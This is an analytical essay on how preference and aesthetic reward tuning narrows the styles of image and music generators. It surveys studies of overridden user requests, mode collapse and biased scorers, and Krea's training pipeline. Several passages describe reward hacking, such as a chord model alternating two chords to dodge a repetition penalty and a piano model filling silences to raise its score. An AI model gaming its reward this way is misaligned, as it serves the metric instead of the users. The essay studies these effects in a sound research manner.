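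### One person's request and everyone's taste

Guo and colleagues accept that an average human preference exists as a statistic, but they object to letting it replace the wishes of the person using the generator. They compare such a generator to a machine that sorts pineapples by the flavour most people like and discards a sour one even when a customer has ordered it. They also argue on political grounds that a user can contest a refusal or ignore a recommendation, but may never get the chance to object when a picture comes out cheerful and clean.

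The majority's taste seems a reasonable default for a prompt such as "a dog", because the generator has to choose some look and the most popular one will disappoint the fewest people. But the prompts in the experiments said explicitly what the user wanted. Ignoring such requests would be justified only if following them made ordinary pictures worse, and Nano Banana's results suggest that it doesn't have to.

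Another reply is that many of the requested qualities are plain defects. This has some force against the 300 captions, because the *VisionReward* guidelines include pictures that are "completely blurry", "indistinguishable" or "greatly unrealistic", and drawing several qualities at random produces requests that few artists would make. A photographer might want blur to suggest speed, but probably not combined with clashing colours and melted shapes. Reporting success separately for each quality would show how much of the failure concerns defects rather than mood or style. For now, the tests with angry and unattractive faces are the best answer, since neither quality is a technical fault.

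How a score weighs faults against the request also matters. *VisionReward* rewards brightness and positive emotion, and Guo and colleagues criticize it for this. But it gives matching the prompt a weight of 2.354, slightly more than all its other questions combined, and gives avoiding a negative emotion a weight of zero. Guo and colleagues did not test *VisionReward*, so whether it would do better than HPSv3 is unknown. The large weight on matching the prompt may help less than it seems to, because a sharp picture of a cat still matches most of a request for a blurry cat.

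The last reply is that newer systems can make attractive images that also follow the prompt. Nano Banana supports this, as do some recent training methods. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose developers first rewarded it for matching the prompt and only then added a reward for aesthetics. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that its preference reward doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt. It therefore adds one score for including what the user requested and another that penalizes unwanted additions.

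These examples show that developers can fix the problem, but they also support the diagnosis, since developers added the separate rewards because a preference score alone isn't enough. A specialized reward can also reintroduce an aesthetic preference. The Qwen team added one for portraits that directly optimizes facial attractiveness, which could conflict with a request like the one Mannering and colleagues tested.

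### Value capture and reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues warn of "value capture", in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it was meant to track. Developers start out wanting to make beautiful images and end up wanting images that score high. Unlike overoptimization, value capture changes what people aim for. The experiments show that the score can diverge from what the user wants, which makes value capture harmful, but they provide no evidence about developers' goals. Some systems have separate rewards for following the prompt, which suggests that at least some developers still distinguish between a high score and what the user wants.

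They use "reversed alignment" to mean that users adapt to the model instead of the model adapting to them. They describe two loops. In the private one, a user asks for decay or grief, gets something glossy, and learns to ask for what the generator does well. In the public one, polished pictures fill people's feeds and become the standard. New raters then bring that standard to the next preference dataset, which makes the next generator glossier.

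Neither loop has been tested, because Guo and colleagues did not follow users or raters over time. The public loop could operate because developers keep collecting new choices. The developers of the system with separate preference and faithfulness rewards trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from April 2025 to June 2026, covering pictures from more than 100 generators. If tastes are drifting towards gloss, later voters should choose the glossier picture more often than earlier voters when shown the same pairs. They might choose it less often if people tire of a look they see everywhere. A study of the private loop could follow new users for several months and check whether those with a heavily tuned generator stop asking for unpopular qualities sooner than others.

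Guo and colleagues also call the loss of social criticism a form of "censorship", by which they mean any narrowing of what a system can express, intended or not. They gave DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea the same prompts about war, pollution and inequality. DanceFlux's versions looked cleaner, and HPSv3 scored them higher in all 20 pairs reported on the poster. This shows which pictures the score favours, but not how much of the message was lost. Guo and colleagues declined to measure that because they considered criticism too subjective to quantify. A modest test still seems possible, in which researchers show viewers the pictures without the prompts and ask what each one is about. If fewer people recognized an anti-war picture as anti-war after tuning, that would be direct evidence of a lost message.

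As a remedy, they propose letting users control how strongly preference tuning affects their pictures. Clark and colleagues' scaling method already offers a simple form of this control. A user who wanted a sad or blurry picture could lower the setting for that prompt and leave it high for others.

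## Music models trained on predicted enjoyment

Developers also tune music generators on learned scores. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) used GRPO to train a piano model using only a prediction of how much people would enjoy a ten-second clip. After 200 training steps, listeners liked the pieces better. After 1,000 steps with no KL penalty, predicted enjoyment was even higher, but the pieces had become alike.

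The model generates MIDI, a format that records which piano keys to press, when and how hard. It has only four layers and learned from about 217,000 piano files. Its prompts gave a time signature and a tempo but no style, so the experiment tests whether pieces become alike, not whether the model overrides requests for a style. A program played each piece on a sampled Yamaha piano, and the scoring model rated the recording.

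### Meta Audiobox Aesthetics

The score comes from a model described in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The model rates speech, music and sound effects on four scales from 1 to 10. Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity, and production complexity reflects how many components the audio has. Content usefulness is how likely someone is to use the clip as source material. Content enjoyment, the scale that Jonason and colleagues chose, covers emotional impact, artistic skill and the listener's own experience.

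The model learned from about 97,000 clips, a third of them music, with three ratings per clip from a pool of 158 raters. To qualify, raters had to give scores that correlated above 0.7 with experts' scores, but only on the two production scales. They were not tested on what they enjoyed, whereas candidates for HPSv3 had to share the artists' preferences. It is unclear who the raters were. Tjandra and colleagues write that the raters represent diverse opinions from the general public, while *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), an account of a competition that used the four scales, describes them as people with audio-related backgrounds.

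The scoring model processes ten seconds at a time. It cuts a longer recording into windows, scores each one and averages the scores, weighting each score $s_i$ by the window's length $\ell_i$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

A three-minute track that repeats the same ten seconds 18 times therefore gets the same score as those ten seconds alone. Shuffling the ten-second windows of a symphony wouldn't change its score either.

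On a test set of 500 music clips, most of them generated, predicted enjoyment had a correlation of 0.66 with the enjoyment ratings of trained listeners. It therefore accounts for about 44% (0.66 squared) of the variation in their ratings. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that accuracy suffered because their training data contained no generated audio. This matters for tuning, where the model scores only generated clips.

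Jonason and colleagues scored excerpts from real piano recordings to show what the numbers mean. These are some of the results for content enjoyment:

| Ten-second excerpt | Predicted enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Chopin, Waltz Op. 69 No. 2 (Ashkenazy) | 7.60 |
| Oscar Peterson, "Someone to Watch Over Me" (live) | 7.48 |
| Ludovico Einaudi, "Nuvole Bianche" | 7.41 |
| Mozart, Piano Sonata K. 545 (Haebler) | 6.95 |
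| Conlon Nancarrow, Study for Player Piano No. 21 | 6.40 |
| Hiromi Uehara, "Blackbird" (live) | 6.27 |
| John Cage, Sonata for Prepared Piano No. 1 | 5.96 |
| Silence | 3.24 |
| White noise | 2.37 |

Einaudi writes gentle, popular pieces. Nancarrow punched piano rolls with rhythms no human could play, and Cage put screws and other objects between piano strings. The ranking mostly fits average taste, but a live version of a Beatles song ranked below Nancarrow, and one excerpt per piece is weak evidence.

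The sound of the instrument also has a large effect on predicted enjoyment. When Jonason and colleagues played the same ten MIDI files through five sampled pianos, average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.35 to 6.60, a wider gap than the one between Einaudi and Nancarrow. The piano model couldn't raise its score by changing the sound, because every piece used the same Yamaha samples, but a model that generates audio directly could do so without improving the music.

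### Two hundred steps

The moderate run used a KL penalty weight of 0.04 and lasted 200 steps, which took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At each step, the model generated eight pieces for each of eight prompts. Predicted enjoyment rose, and so did the three scores that training did not reward.

Jonason and colleagues then compared 1,000 pieces from before tuning with 1,000 from after. The original model sometimes produced only a few notes or left beats empty. The tuned model left almost no beat empty, and most of its pieces had around 70 notes. Its pieces also had more simultaneous notes, more low notes and a wider range of pitches, and they were softer on average but had larger changes in loudness. Since silence scores only 3.24, filling the gaps was probably an easy way to raise the score. Even this mild tuning made the number of notes more uniform across pieces.

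Fourteen people from a university computer science department each rated 30 clips from 1 to 10, half from the original model and half from the tuned one, without knowing which was which. The original model's clips averaged 4.08, and the tuned model's averaged 1.22 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.83. The true difference may be larger, because the analysis left out four prompts for which the original model had produced silence.

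The benefit varied between listeners, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.87 points. If it follows a bell curve, about one listener in 12 would enjoy the original model's pieces more, despite the clear improvement on average. This figure is rough because it is based on 14 listeners.

Many of the tuned pieces also scored higher than the real performances in the table. Jonason and colleagues treat this as a fault in the score, which seems right, since their listeners rated the tuned model's clips at only about 5.3 out of 10.

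### A thousand steps

For the aggressive run, Jonason and colleagues removed the KL penalty and trained for 1,000 steps, and the scores kept rising. The evidence that the pieces became alike comes from averaged piano rolls. A piano roll is a grid with a row for each pitch and a column for each moment, where a cell is filled while that note sounds. Averaging the rolls of 1,000 pieces gives the share of pieces that play each note at each moment. The average is a blur if the pieces differ, but looks like a piece of music if they are nearly the same. In the paper's averages for the original model and three tuned ones, the patterns become more distinct as the training becomes more aggressive.

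These pictures are convincing, but they aren't a diversity statistic. The same averages could supply one, since two pieces picked at random differ in a given cell with probability $2p(1-p)$. Adding this up over the grid,

$$D = \sum_{\text{cells}} 2p(1-p),$$

gives the average number of cells in which two pieces differ. It would miss some kinds of sameness, because the same tune in two different keys fills different cells.

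The long run changed both the length of training and the penalty, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the collapse. Listeners rated only the 200-step model, so we also don't know whether the collapsed model's clips are unpleasant, which would be overoptimization, or individually as enjoyable as before but all alike.

### Chords for a live melody

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* by Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), musicians played with a collapsed model. The system adds chords in real time while a person improvises a melody. Networks that have learned which chords go with which melodies provide its reward, so the reward measures harmonic fit rather than enjoyment. But like an enjoyment score, it rates one performance at a time.

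Reinforcement learning on this reward made the chords fit better but reduced their variety, which Wu and colleagues measured with the Vendi score. Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus prevented this loss of variety. Training also penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords avoids that penalty. One of the 12 musicians in the user study complained that ReaLchords, the earlier system used for comparison, kept giving "the same two chords".

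Their remedy adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs, and continues learning as the model changes. If $D(y)$ is its estimate of the probability that a sequence $y$ is real, the extra reward is $-\log(1 - D(y))$. An ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of real and generated sequences would estimate $D(y) = p_{\text{real}}(y) / (p_{\text{real}}(y) + \pi(y))$, where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of the sequence in real songs and under the model. The reward then becomes

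$$\log\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

The reward for a sequence, such as a pair of chords, falls as the model uses it more often, whereas a fixed score gives the same reward however often the model repeats it.

In simulations, the discriminator restored much of the variety without making the chords fit less well. Musicians rated the new system significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The simulations are a better test of the discriminator because they compare the new system with an otherwise identical version without it, whereas ReaLchords also had less training data.

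### MusicRL and how much listeners disagree

Large-scale training on listeners' choices began with *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), which its developers at Google DeepMind describe as the first music generator tuned on human feedback. They started from MusicLM, which generates music from text as a sequence of codes. Visitors to a public test site typed a prompt, heard two 20-second clips and could award one of them a trophy. Cideron and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 300,000 of these choices and used it to tune MusicLM. Leaving out ties, raters preferred the tuned model to the original 74% of the time. They preferred a version tuned instead on acoustic quality and on matching the prompt 83% of the time, and combining the two approaches worked best.

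The reward model predicted only 60% of the choices in a held-out set. To see how hard the task was, the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the users 60% of the time. By comparison, people agree about 73% to 77% of the time when judging text summaries.

Cideron and colleagues call the two 60% figures comparable, but a model that always picks the more popular clip can match a listener's choice more often than another listener does. Suppose every pair divides listeners 72 to 28. Two people then agree with probability $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60$, while the model is right 72% of the time. If listeners are instead unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 60% of the time, but the model is also right only 60% of the time. So the reward model may have been close to the best possible accuracy or well short of it.

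In either case, most preferences between such clips were probably weak, and tuning can turn a weak preference into near-uniform output, as in the earlier example of glossy and plain pictures.

Side-by-side tests don't reveal this convergence, because listeners hear only one clip from each model at a time. A model that produced the same excellent track for every workout music request could win every comparison.

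### Scoring one piece or a whole set

Detecting that pieces of music sound alike requires a reward for the whole set, because a score for single pieces doesn't compare them with each other. As with pictures, replacing every piece with a copy of the top-scoring one therefore never lowers the average score.

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of reward on the same text-to-music diffusion model, which generates 32-second instrumental pieces. One of its single-piece rewards is an ordinary aesthetic score, from a predictor trained on 2,301 ratings that 63 people gave to 1,676 generated pieces. Each piece received about 1.4 ratings on average, so many of the training scores reflect one person's opinion, as in two of the three datasets behind the LAION score. The predictor does not receive the prompt.

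Most of the other rewards use the Fréchet audio distance, or FAD, which compares the average and the spread of a set of generated audio with those of a reference collection. The full calculation uses embeddings with many dimensions, but for a single feature it reduces to

$$(m - m_{\text{ref}})^2 + (s - s_{\text{ref}})^2$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is tempo, and the reference recordings average 110 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 25. A set of pieces that all run at exactly 110 has a distance of $25^2 = 625$, although each piece has a perfectly ordinary tempo. A set with the same average and the same spread as the reference has a distance of zero.

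Bai and colleagues also calculated a per-song version. It cuts one piece into short chunks and compares the chunks with the reference collection, so $s$ measures variety within the piece. A model could make the same well-varied piece every time and still get a good result.

A whole-set reward gives one score for a batch of music without showing which pieces raised or lowered it. DRAGON therefore generates two pieces for each prompt and puts one in each of two sets. The set with the higher reward becomes the positive set. DRAGON then goes through the prompts one at a time, swapping the two pieces and keeping the swap if it raises the positive set's reward. After one pass, training makes the pieces in the positive set more likely and those in the other set less likely, using a loss related to DPO. With a single-piece reward, DRAGON puts the higher-scoring piece from each pair in the positive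 set.

Training on the per-song distance lowered the Vendi score by an average of 17.7% over eight runs with different encoders and reference collections, while training on the whole-set distance lowered it by only 3.2%. But the whole-set models also improved less in quality. According to the aesthetic predictor, they beat the untuned model on an average of about 54% of prompts, compared with about 60% for the per-song models. The per-song model did better in seven of the eight matched pairs of runs. The whole-set models may therefore have kept some of their variety because they changed less.

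These diversity figures compare one piece from each of 2,185 prompts. They measure how much the music varies between prompts, but not how much it varies when a user repeats the same prompt.

Bai and colleagues also used the Vendi score as the reward. The score rose by 41%, but the music became distorted because nothing in the reward favoured good music. When training switched at random between the Vendi score and the aesthetic score, both scores improved.

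A whole-set reward can also be flawed. In one run, Bai and colleagues trained the model to match the recordings of the Song Describer Dataset, using embeddings from CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound. The tuned model beat the untuned one in 83% of comparisons on that measure, but lost every comparison when they computed the distance to the same recordings with a different encoder. Even without such errors, matching a collection preserves only the variety in that collection.

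In a listening test, 21 people compared the untuned model with two of the tuned ones. The model tuned on predicted aesthetics won 60.2% of its comparisons and a per-song model won 61.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the aesthetic predictor's scores, the first model had won 85%. Bai and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the predictor. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because people disagree about music, which pulls any win rate towards 50%. The test used five-second clips. It did not include the whole-set models, so it is unknown whether listeners would hear an improvement in those.

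### A steadier tempo within each piece

Reports on music tuning often describe the results as more consistent, which can mean two different things. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims for one of them, making each piece more consistent from start to finish. It uses DPO to tune two flow matching models on three rewards: matching the prompt, production quality as rated by Audiobox, and "semantic consistency". The third reward uses a network that assigns each moment of music to one of 1,024 learned categories, and it is higher when the music fits those categories clearly. Very high values tended to mean silence or noise, so Ziv and colleagues set an upper limit.

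To measure rhythmic stability, they estimated the tempo in 3.33-second windows and calculated the standard deviation of these estimates within each piece. The last column below is the distance from the music in MusicCaps, a collection of captioned clips.

| Model | Production quality | Content enjoyment | Tempo variation within a piece | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, untuned | 7.08 | 6.50 | 9.09 | 2.70 |
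| 400M, prompted for high scores | 8.25 | 7.08 | 8.67 | 8.73 |
| 400M, tuned | 8.10 | 7.18 | 7.57 | 6.47 |
| 1B, untuned | 7.13 | 6.69 | 8.01 | 4.96 |
| 1B, tuned | 8.26 | 7.72 | 6.11 | 11.26 |

A steadier tempo within a piece doesn't mean that different pieces have the same tempo. If $T$ is the tempo in a randomly chosen window of a randomly chosen piece, its variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \text{average variance within pieces} + \text{variance between the pieces' average tempos}$$

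Tempo can vary within a piece or between pieces. Four pieces that run steadily at 60, 90, 120 and 150 beats per minute vary only between pieces, while four that all drift in the same way from 60 to 150 vary only within them. Ziv and colleagues reduced the variation within pieces, which most listeners would welcome in dance music but might mind in a romantic piano piece. Collapse would reduce the variation between pieces, which their measure doesn't include.

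FAD more than doubled for both models, which is more worrying. Less variety between pieces would increase it, but so would a shift to a different, equally varied kind of music. MusicCaps also includes poor recordings, so a model that always sounds clean will differ from it. Cleaner sound probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because in another test the distance from a held-out set of high-quality tracks also more than doubled, from 0.78 to 1.76.

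The second row of the table shows results from a model without DPO. Its training prompts stated each clip's scores, and Ziv and colleagues then prompted it for exceptionally high scores. That alone moved its music further from the reference than tuning did. A developer can therefore pull a model towards high-scoring music by labelling the training data with scores and requesting the top of the range.

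Listeners preferred the tuned version of the larger model. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by about 17 percentage points in overall preference and 43 points for audio quality. There was no clear difference in how well the music matched the prompt.

### Song generators tuned in 2026

Newer work applies these methods to complete songs with vocals. *MuseCritic* (2026) presents a reward model that writes a critique of a song before scoring it on five aspects. It uses the average of the five scores as the reward for training a 0.6-billion-parameter song generator with GRPO. Training raised all nine quality measures used to check the generator, four from Audiobox and five from SongEval, another learned scorer. The gains were small, at most 0.15 points, after only one pass through 500 prompts. All nine measures score one song at a time, so they can't show whether the songs became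 more alike.

*LeVo 2* (2026) describes a song generator whose developers use human listeners and several aesthetic models to check for reward hacking during training. Using several scorers can reveal an error that only one of them makes, but to detect sameness, someone would have to listen to many songs from the same version of the model and compare them.

*TuneJury* (2026), which introduces an open preference score for music, reports a result that goes against the general pattern. It used the score to pick the best of up to 32 clips, without training the generator, and the picks became more varied for two of the four generators. The average distance between the picks for 100 prompts increased by 39% for AudioLDM2 and by 66% for a fast version of ACE-Step, and hardly changed for two versions of MusicGen. Selection like this can also narrow the output a great deal. For example, a style that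 makes up 20% of the clips and always scores highest would be picked in 99.9% of groups of 32.

A preference score therefore doesn't have to favour a single sound. In the ACE-Step case, the unselected clips were already very similar, with an average distance of 0.09, so the score may have been picking out clips that departed from the model's usual output. However, the selected music drifted from the reference recordings at the largest group sizes. Selection also happens only once, whereas training repeats it thousands of times, each time starting from a model that earlier rounds have already shifted.

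### Sameness without a preference score

Uniform music may have causes other than preference tuning. *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the open models MusicGen, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step. The researchers wrote prompts automatically with five methods, from leaving the prompt blank to filling the grammatical structure of real captions with random musical words. They generated 10,000 instrumental tracks per method and model, and used CLAP embeddings to compare them with human-made recordings.

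| | Average distance between tracks | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made music | 0.61 | |
| DiffRhythm | 0.52 | 0.216 |
| MusicGen | 0.42 | 0.163 |
| ACE-Step | 0.33 | 0.245 |

Music from all three models was less varied than the human-made music. The models overused common keys such as C and G major and common instruments such as piano, drums and bass guitar, and loudness patterns differed less from track to track. Tempo, however, varied at least as much as in the human recordings. The blank prompts lower the averages in the table somewhat, but Keating and colleagues report that every generated set was less varied than the human one.

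They also conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. With blank prompts excluded, the typical difference between two prompting methods was about a quarter of the difference between two models. But this is weak evidence about how well a single prompt works. Most of the methods drew their words from the same captions, so their prompts probably mentioned electric guitar about equally often, and a model that followed every prompt would produce similar totals under each method. The comparison with human music doesn't depend on this argument and is stronger evidence.

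MusicGen appeared in 2023, before MusicRL introduced tuning on human feedback, so preference tuning can't explain why its music is less varied than human music. ACE-Step, the least varied of the three models, is an even clearer case. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) states that the model's reinforcement learning uses no external reward model or human preferences. Its rewards come from within the model, for example from how clearly its attention follows the lyrics.

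Other parts of the model's training could also have narrowed its output. Gong and colleagues started with 20 million pairs of text and music, later kept the top half by quality, and finished with 2 million tracks that scored high on matching their descriptions. They write that this last stage shifted the objective away from diversity and towards following instructions. They also cut generation from 50 steps to eight, and a language model chooses details such as key and tempo when the user doesn't specify them. If it usually chooses C or G major, that alone would be enough to produce the skew that Keating and colleagues found. Nobody has tested these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

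A tuned music model's uniform sound is evidence that the preference score reduced variety only if the same model was more varied before tuning. SMART, DRAGON and the chord accompaniment study all make that comparison, but MADlibs does not.

### Suno and other commercial services

*Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public comparison of commercial music generators. It covers 73,000 tracks that Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion generated based on profiles of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries. A language model turned each profile into a style description and wrote lyrics, and the researchers compared the generated tracks with the artist's real ones.

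The generated music was furthest from the real recordings for artists from Africa and from southern and western Asia, and closest for North American artists. Solak and colleagues then looked more closely at the six regional genres with the worst results. For five of them, Mureka's tracks were closer to real pop and rock than to real music of the requested genre. Suno's opera and its ghazals, a form of sung poetry from South Asia and the Middle East, were also closer to real pop than to their own genres.

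That is a loss of style coverage, like that of the tuned image generators that made glossy pictures when users asked for something else. But scarce training data could cause it even without a preference score. A model trained on few ghazals may produce something closer to the pop songs that are more common in its training data. The regional pattern fits this explanation. So does the result that K-pop and southern hip hop, two regional styles with a lot of music online, did nearly as well as mainstream genres. A preference score could add to the problem if its raters rarely listened to ghazals.

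A music generator can score well on Audiobox's aesthetic scales without having been trained on them, so a high score doesn't show that it was. In a comparison by Gong and colleagues, a version of ACE-Step with no reinforcement learning scored 7.42 for content enjoyment, compared with 7.69 for Suno's version 5 and 7.45 for Udio. It also had the highest content usefulness score of all the systems, at 8.09.

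Solak and colleagues describe all four services as commercial black boxes. The companies have not disclosed enough about their training to show whether they use preference scores, so the cause of the drift towards pop is unknown. *Bias beyond Borders* compares tracks made for different artists, so it does not measure how much tracks from the same prompt vary. Outsiders could measure this by running one prompt a hundred times on each service and comparing the tracks. Only the companies could find the cause of the drift, by running the same prompts through their models as they were before tuning.

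## Krea's attempts to remove the default look

Krea, a company that makes image tools for designers and artists, has twice trained a generator to avoid the default look. It released the first, FLUX.1 Krea, in July 2025, after tuning it to one chosen taste instead of the pooled preferences of a broad public. For Krea 2, announced in May 2026, the company trained a new generator from scratch and aimed for as many styles as possible. Krea has described its training stage by stage, which helps show where a default look comes from. But most of the evidence is Krea's description of its own product, and its report on Krea 2 includes no measurements of variety.

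### Waxy skin and biased scorers

Krea calls the default look the "AI look". *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of the company's 2025 announcement, lists overly blurred backgrounds, waxy skin and bland compositions among its signs. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), which quotes the announcement at length, gives Krea's explanation that developers had focused on correctness, such as whether a generator could show a horse riding an astronaut, and had neglected style. Krea also says they had relied on the same few aesthetic reward models to choose training images and judge results.

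Krea found the LAION score strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The audit by Taylor and colleagues supports the finding about women, at least for captions, but provides little evidence about blur, texture or brightness.

The summary also mentions that many of these scorers are versions of CLIP that take images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 image to that size leaves about 5% of its pixels. Skin pores mostly disappear, so a generator probably loses little or no score by smoothing them away. This could explain waxy skin even if no rater preferred it.

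### Tuning on a single taste

Krea wants a generator to learn as many styles, objects and places as possible in its first stage of training, as well as what bad pictures look like. The later stages, called post-training, should then narrow the output. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes this as intentional mode collapse. So Krea accepts narrowing but objects to using a general-purpose score to choose what remains.

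For this plan, Krea needed a generator that nobody had already tuned toward a narrow range of styles. Black Forest Labs supplied flux-dev-raw, an early version of FLUX with 12 billion parameters. Krea fine-tuned it on pictures its staff had picked by hand and pictures from its earlier generator, Krea 1. It then ran several rounds of preference tuning, using choices by annotators who knew the model's weaknesses. Krea says fewer than a million examples were enough. It also tried training a classifier to recognize AI-looking pictures and using it as a reward, but fine-tuning directly on good photographs was more reliable.

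Krea argues that pooling helps with goals such as correct anatomy or readable text, where there is a right answer, but hurts with taste. Its example is one user who loves high fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model tuned on both people's choices leans too little towards either style to satisfy them. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the announcement, reports what Krea says it got from mixed tastes: simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a narrower range of colour treatments. (The next section works out when pooled tastes produce a compromise that nobody asked for.)

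### A new house style

Tuning a generator on one taste can narrow its output more than tuning it on a mixture of tastes. Suppose raters who share a taste choose the same style in 90% of comparisons, while a mixed group chooses it in 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gaps between the two styles are about 2.2 and 0.41. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning on the shared taste multiplies the ratio of the favoured style to the other by 81, compared with 2.25 for the mixed group. People who share the opinionated model's taste would find it more attractive, but its output would be more uniform for all users.

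Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, nevertheless uses "opinionated" to mean that the model makes diverse, visually interesting images. It also says that people preferred the model to earlier open generators and liked it about as much as the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. Side-by-side preferences don't measure diversity, and the announcement gives no figures for it.

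In three informal comparisons, the blog post's author had a language model describe a photograph, then gave the description to FLUX.1 Krea and to OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's version of one portrait had shiny skin and a heavily blurred background, and Krea's did not. The comparisons show that the default had changed, but with only one picture per generator for each description, they don't show how much FLUX.1 Krea's pictures vary.

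Guo and colleagues provide better evidence. In their tests of unpopular requests, FLUX.1 Krea followed 78% of the prompts and FLUX.1-dev followed 56%, so Krea's new aesthetic apparently overrides users' requests less often. A developer could separately measure how much each model's images vary for the same prompt by running both models a hundred times on each of a few dozen short prompts.

The blog post predicts that studios will train opinionated models and that public developers will use distinctive taste to stand out. That could make the market more varied even if each model had a narrow style. But it would help only people who can choose among several models, and only if developers' tastes differ. If every company reacts to glossy pictures by tuning towards grainy snapshots, users will get another default look.

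### Krea 2's training data

When Krea (2026) announced the new model, it said it wanted AI to feel "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". It no longer described an opinionated generator as the goal. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon et al.) explains how the company pursued the new goal, starting with the pictures used for pretraining.

They argue that filtering by aesthetic score removes pictures whose supposed faults, such as motion blur, are deliberate. In the conference talk *Training Krea 2* (AI Engineer, 2026), lead author Sangwu Lee gives the example of low-resolution footage from old television screens, which some people like for its look. An unattractive picture can also be useful if its caption is accurate, because the generator learns what to avoid when a user asks it to.

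Krea still used aesthetic scores. As training moved to higher resolutions, it added quality and aesthetic filters, but only to remove extremely poor pictures, never to show high-scoring ones more often. Removing pictures can change the mix of styles much less than repeating them. Suppose glossy pictures make up 20% of a collection. If a filter removes 5% of the collection, all from other styles, the glossy share rises to 21%. If the developer instead shows each glossy picture four times as often, it rises to 50%. However, removing the lowest-scoring pictures can still eliminate a rare style that the scorer rates poorly, and Lee and colleagues don't give their thresholds.

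Krea also used purpose-built classifiers to exclude AI-generated pictures from pretraining. It found that even a small proportion of them biased the output, because generated pictures are easier to learn than real ones. Lee calls synthetic data "so sticky" and says that a model trained on it picks up the look of ChatGPT's or Google's generator. Krea did use generated pictures later, in preference tuning, as any method that compares a model's outputs has to.

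Before fine-tuning, Krea also sorted its pictures into clusters and sampled from them so that common subjects didn't crowd out unusual ones. It searched its captions for about 5 million concepts from Wikipedia and gave priority to pictures of the rare ones. These steps help the generator draw more kinds of things, but not necessarily in more styles.

### Hand-picked pictures and in-house raters

Krea then did supervised fine-tuning on a small set of attractive pictures chosen by hand. It trained separate versions for different visual domains and merged them into one general model by combining their parameters. Merging worked less well later in training, when improvements to one version began to conflict with improvements to another.

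Lee and colleagues found the hand-picked pictures particularly useful against high saturation and texture problems, which were common in earlier versions of the model. Those versions had no preference tuning, and Krea had excluded AI-generated pictures and not favoured high aesthetic scores. So at least part of the look, the excessive saturation, can appear without an aesthetic reward.

Krea then tuned the model on preferences in two stages. The first used a large set of automatically produced pairs, most with at least one picture from the current model. The second used only human choices, all made in-house by people who knew the model's strengths and quirks. A rater who has seen a thousand smooth, golden portraits can recognize them as the model's default style and mark them down, while a new viewer may simply find them pretty. The drawback is that one company's employees decide what counts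 as a good picture.

Krea also ran into a problem with DPO, which rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected pictures, regardless of whether either rises or falls. If the preferred picture's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected picture's falls by 3, the gap grows by 2 and the loss improves, even though the model is now less likely to make the better picture. The lost probability goes to pictures outside the comparison. Lee and colleagues saw both probabilities fall across several datasets, and the model eventually developed fine-grained visual artifacts. Their modified method, STPO, adds a term to the loss to limit the fall.

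### Four rewards

The last main stage was reinforcement learning, using a method similar to GRPO and four rewards: general aesthetics, prompt following, text rendering, and avoiding artifacts such as extra fingers. For prompt following, a judge model checked each picture against a list of requirements drawn from its prompt. Krea added the artifact reward because training on aesthetics and prompt following alone produced pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had malformed limbs or distorted text.

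Krea took care with its data, but the aesthetic reward had the most influence in this stage. The reward is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so although Krea may have changed whose taste it represents, it still gives each picture a single score. Krea also tried a model that compares two pictures together, but chose the single score as the better trade-off between efficiency and quality.

Krea's choice of prompts may limit the damage. Krea continuously analysed the scores of each prompt's pictures, and it removed or gave less weight to prompts whose pictures all scored about the same. This avoids some of the cases in which GRPO turns a trivial difference in score into a large update to the model. Lee and colleagues describe a reward for variety in the prompt expander, where they had seen a collapse, but they describe none for the image generator.

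### The prompt expander's collapse

Krea trained Krea 2 mostly on long, detailed captions, but users often type only a few words. A language model called a prompt expander rewrites the user's prompt to add the missing details before the generator receives it. When the prompt is short, the expander therefore determines much of the style.

Krea first trained the expander to turn short prompts into full captions, with extra examples of artistic pictures and some bias towards photography. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the expander wrote a longer prompt, the generator made a picture from it, and the picture's quality scores formed part of the expander's reward. Krea also checked whether the longer prompt stayed faithful to the original.

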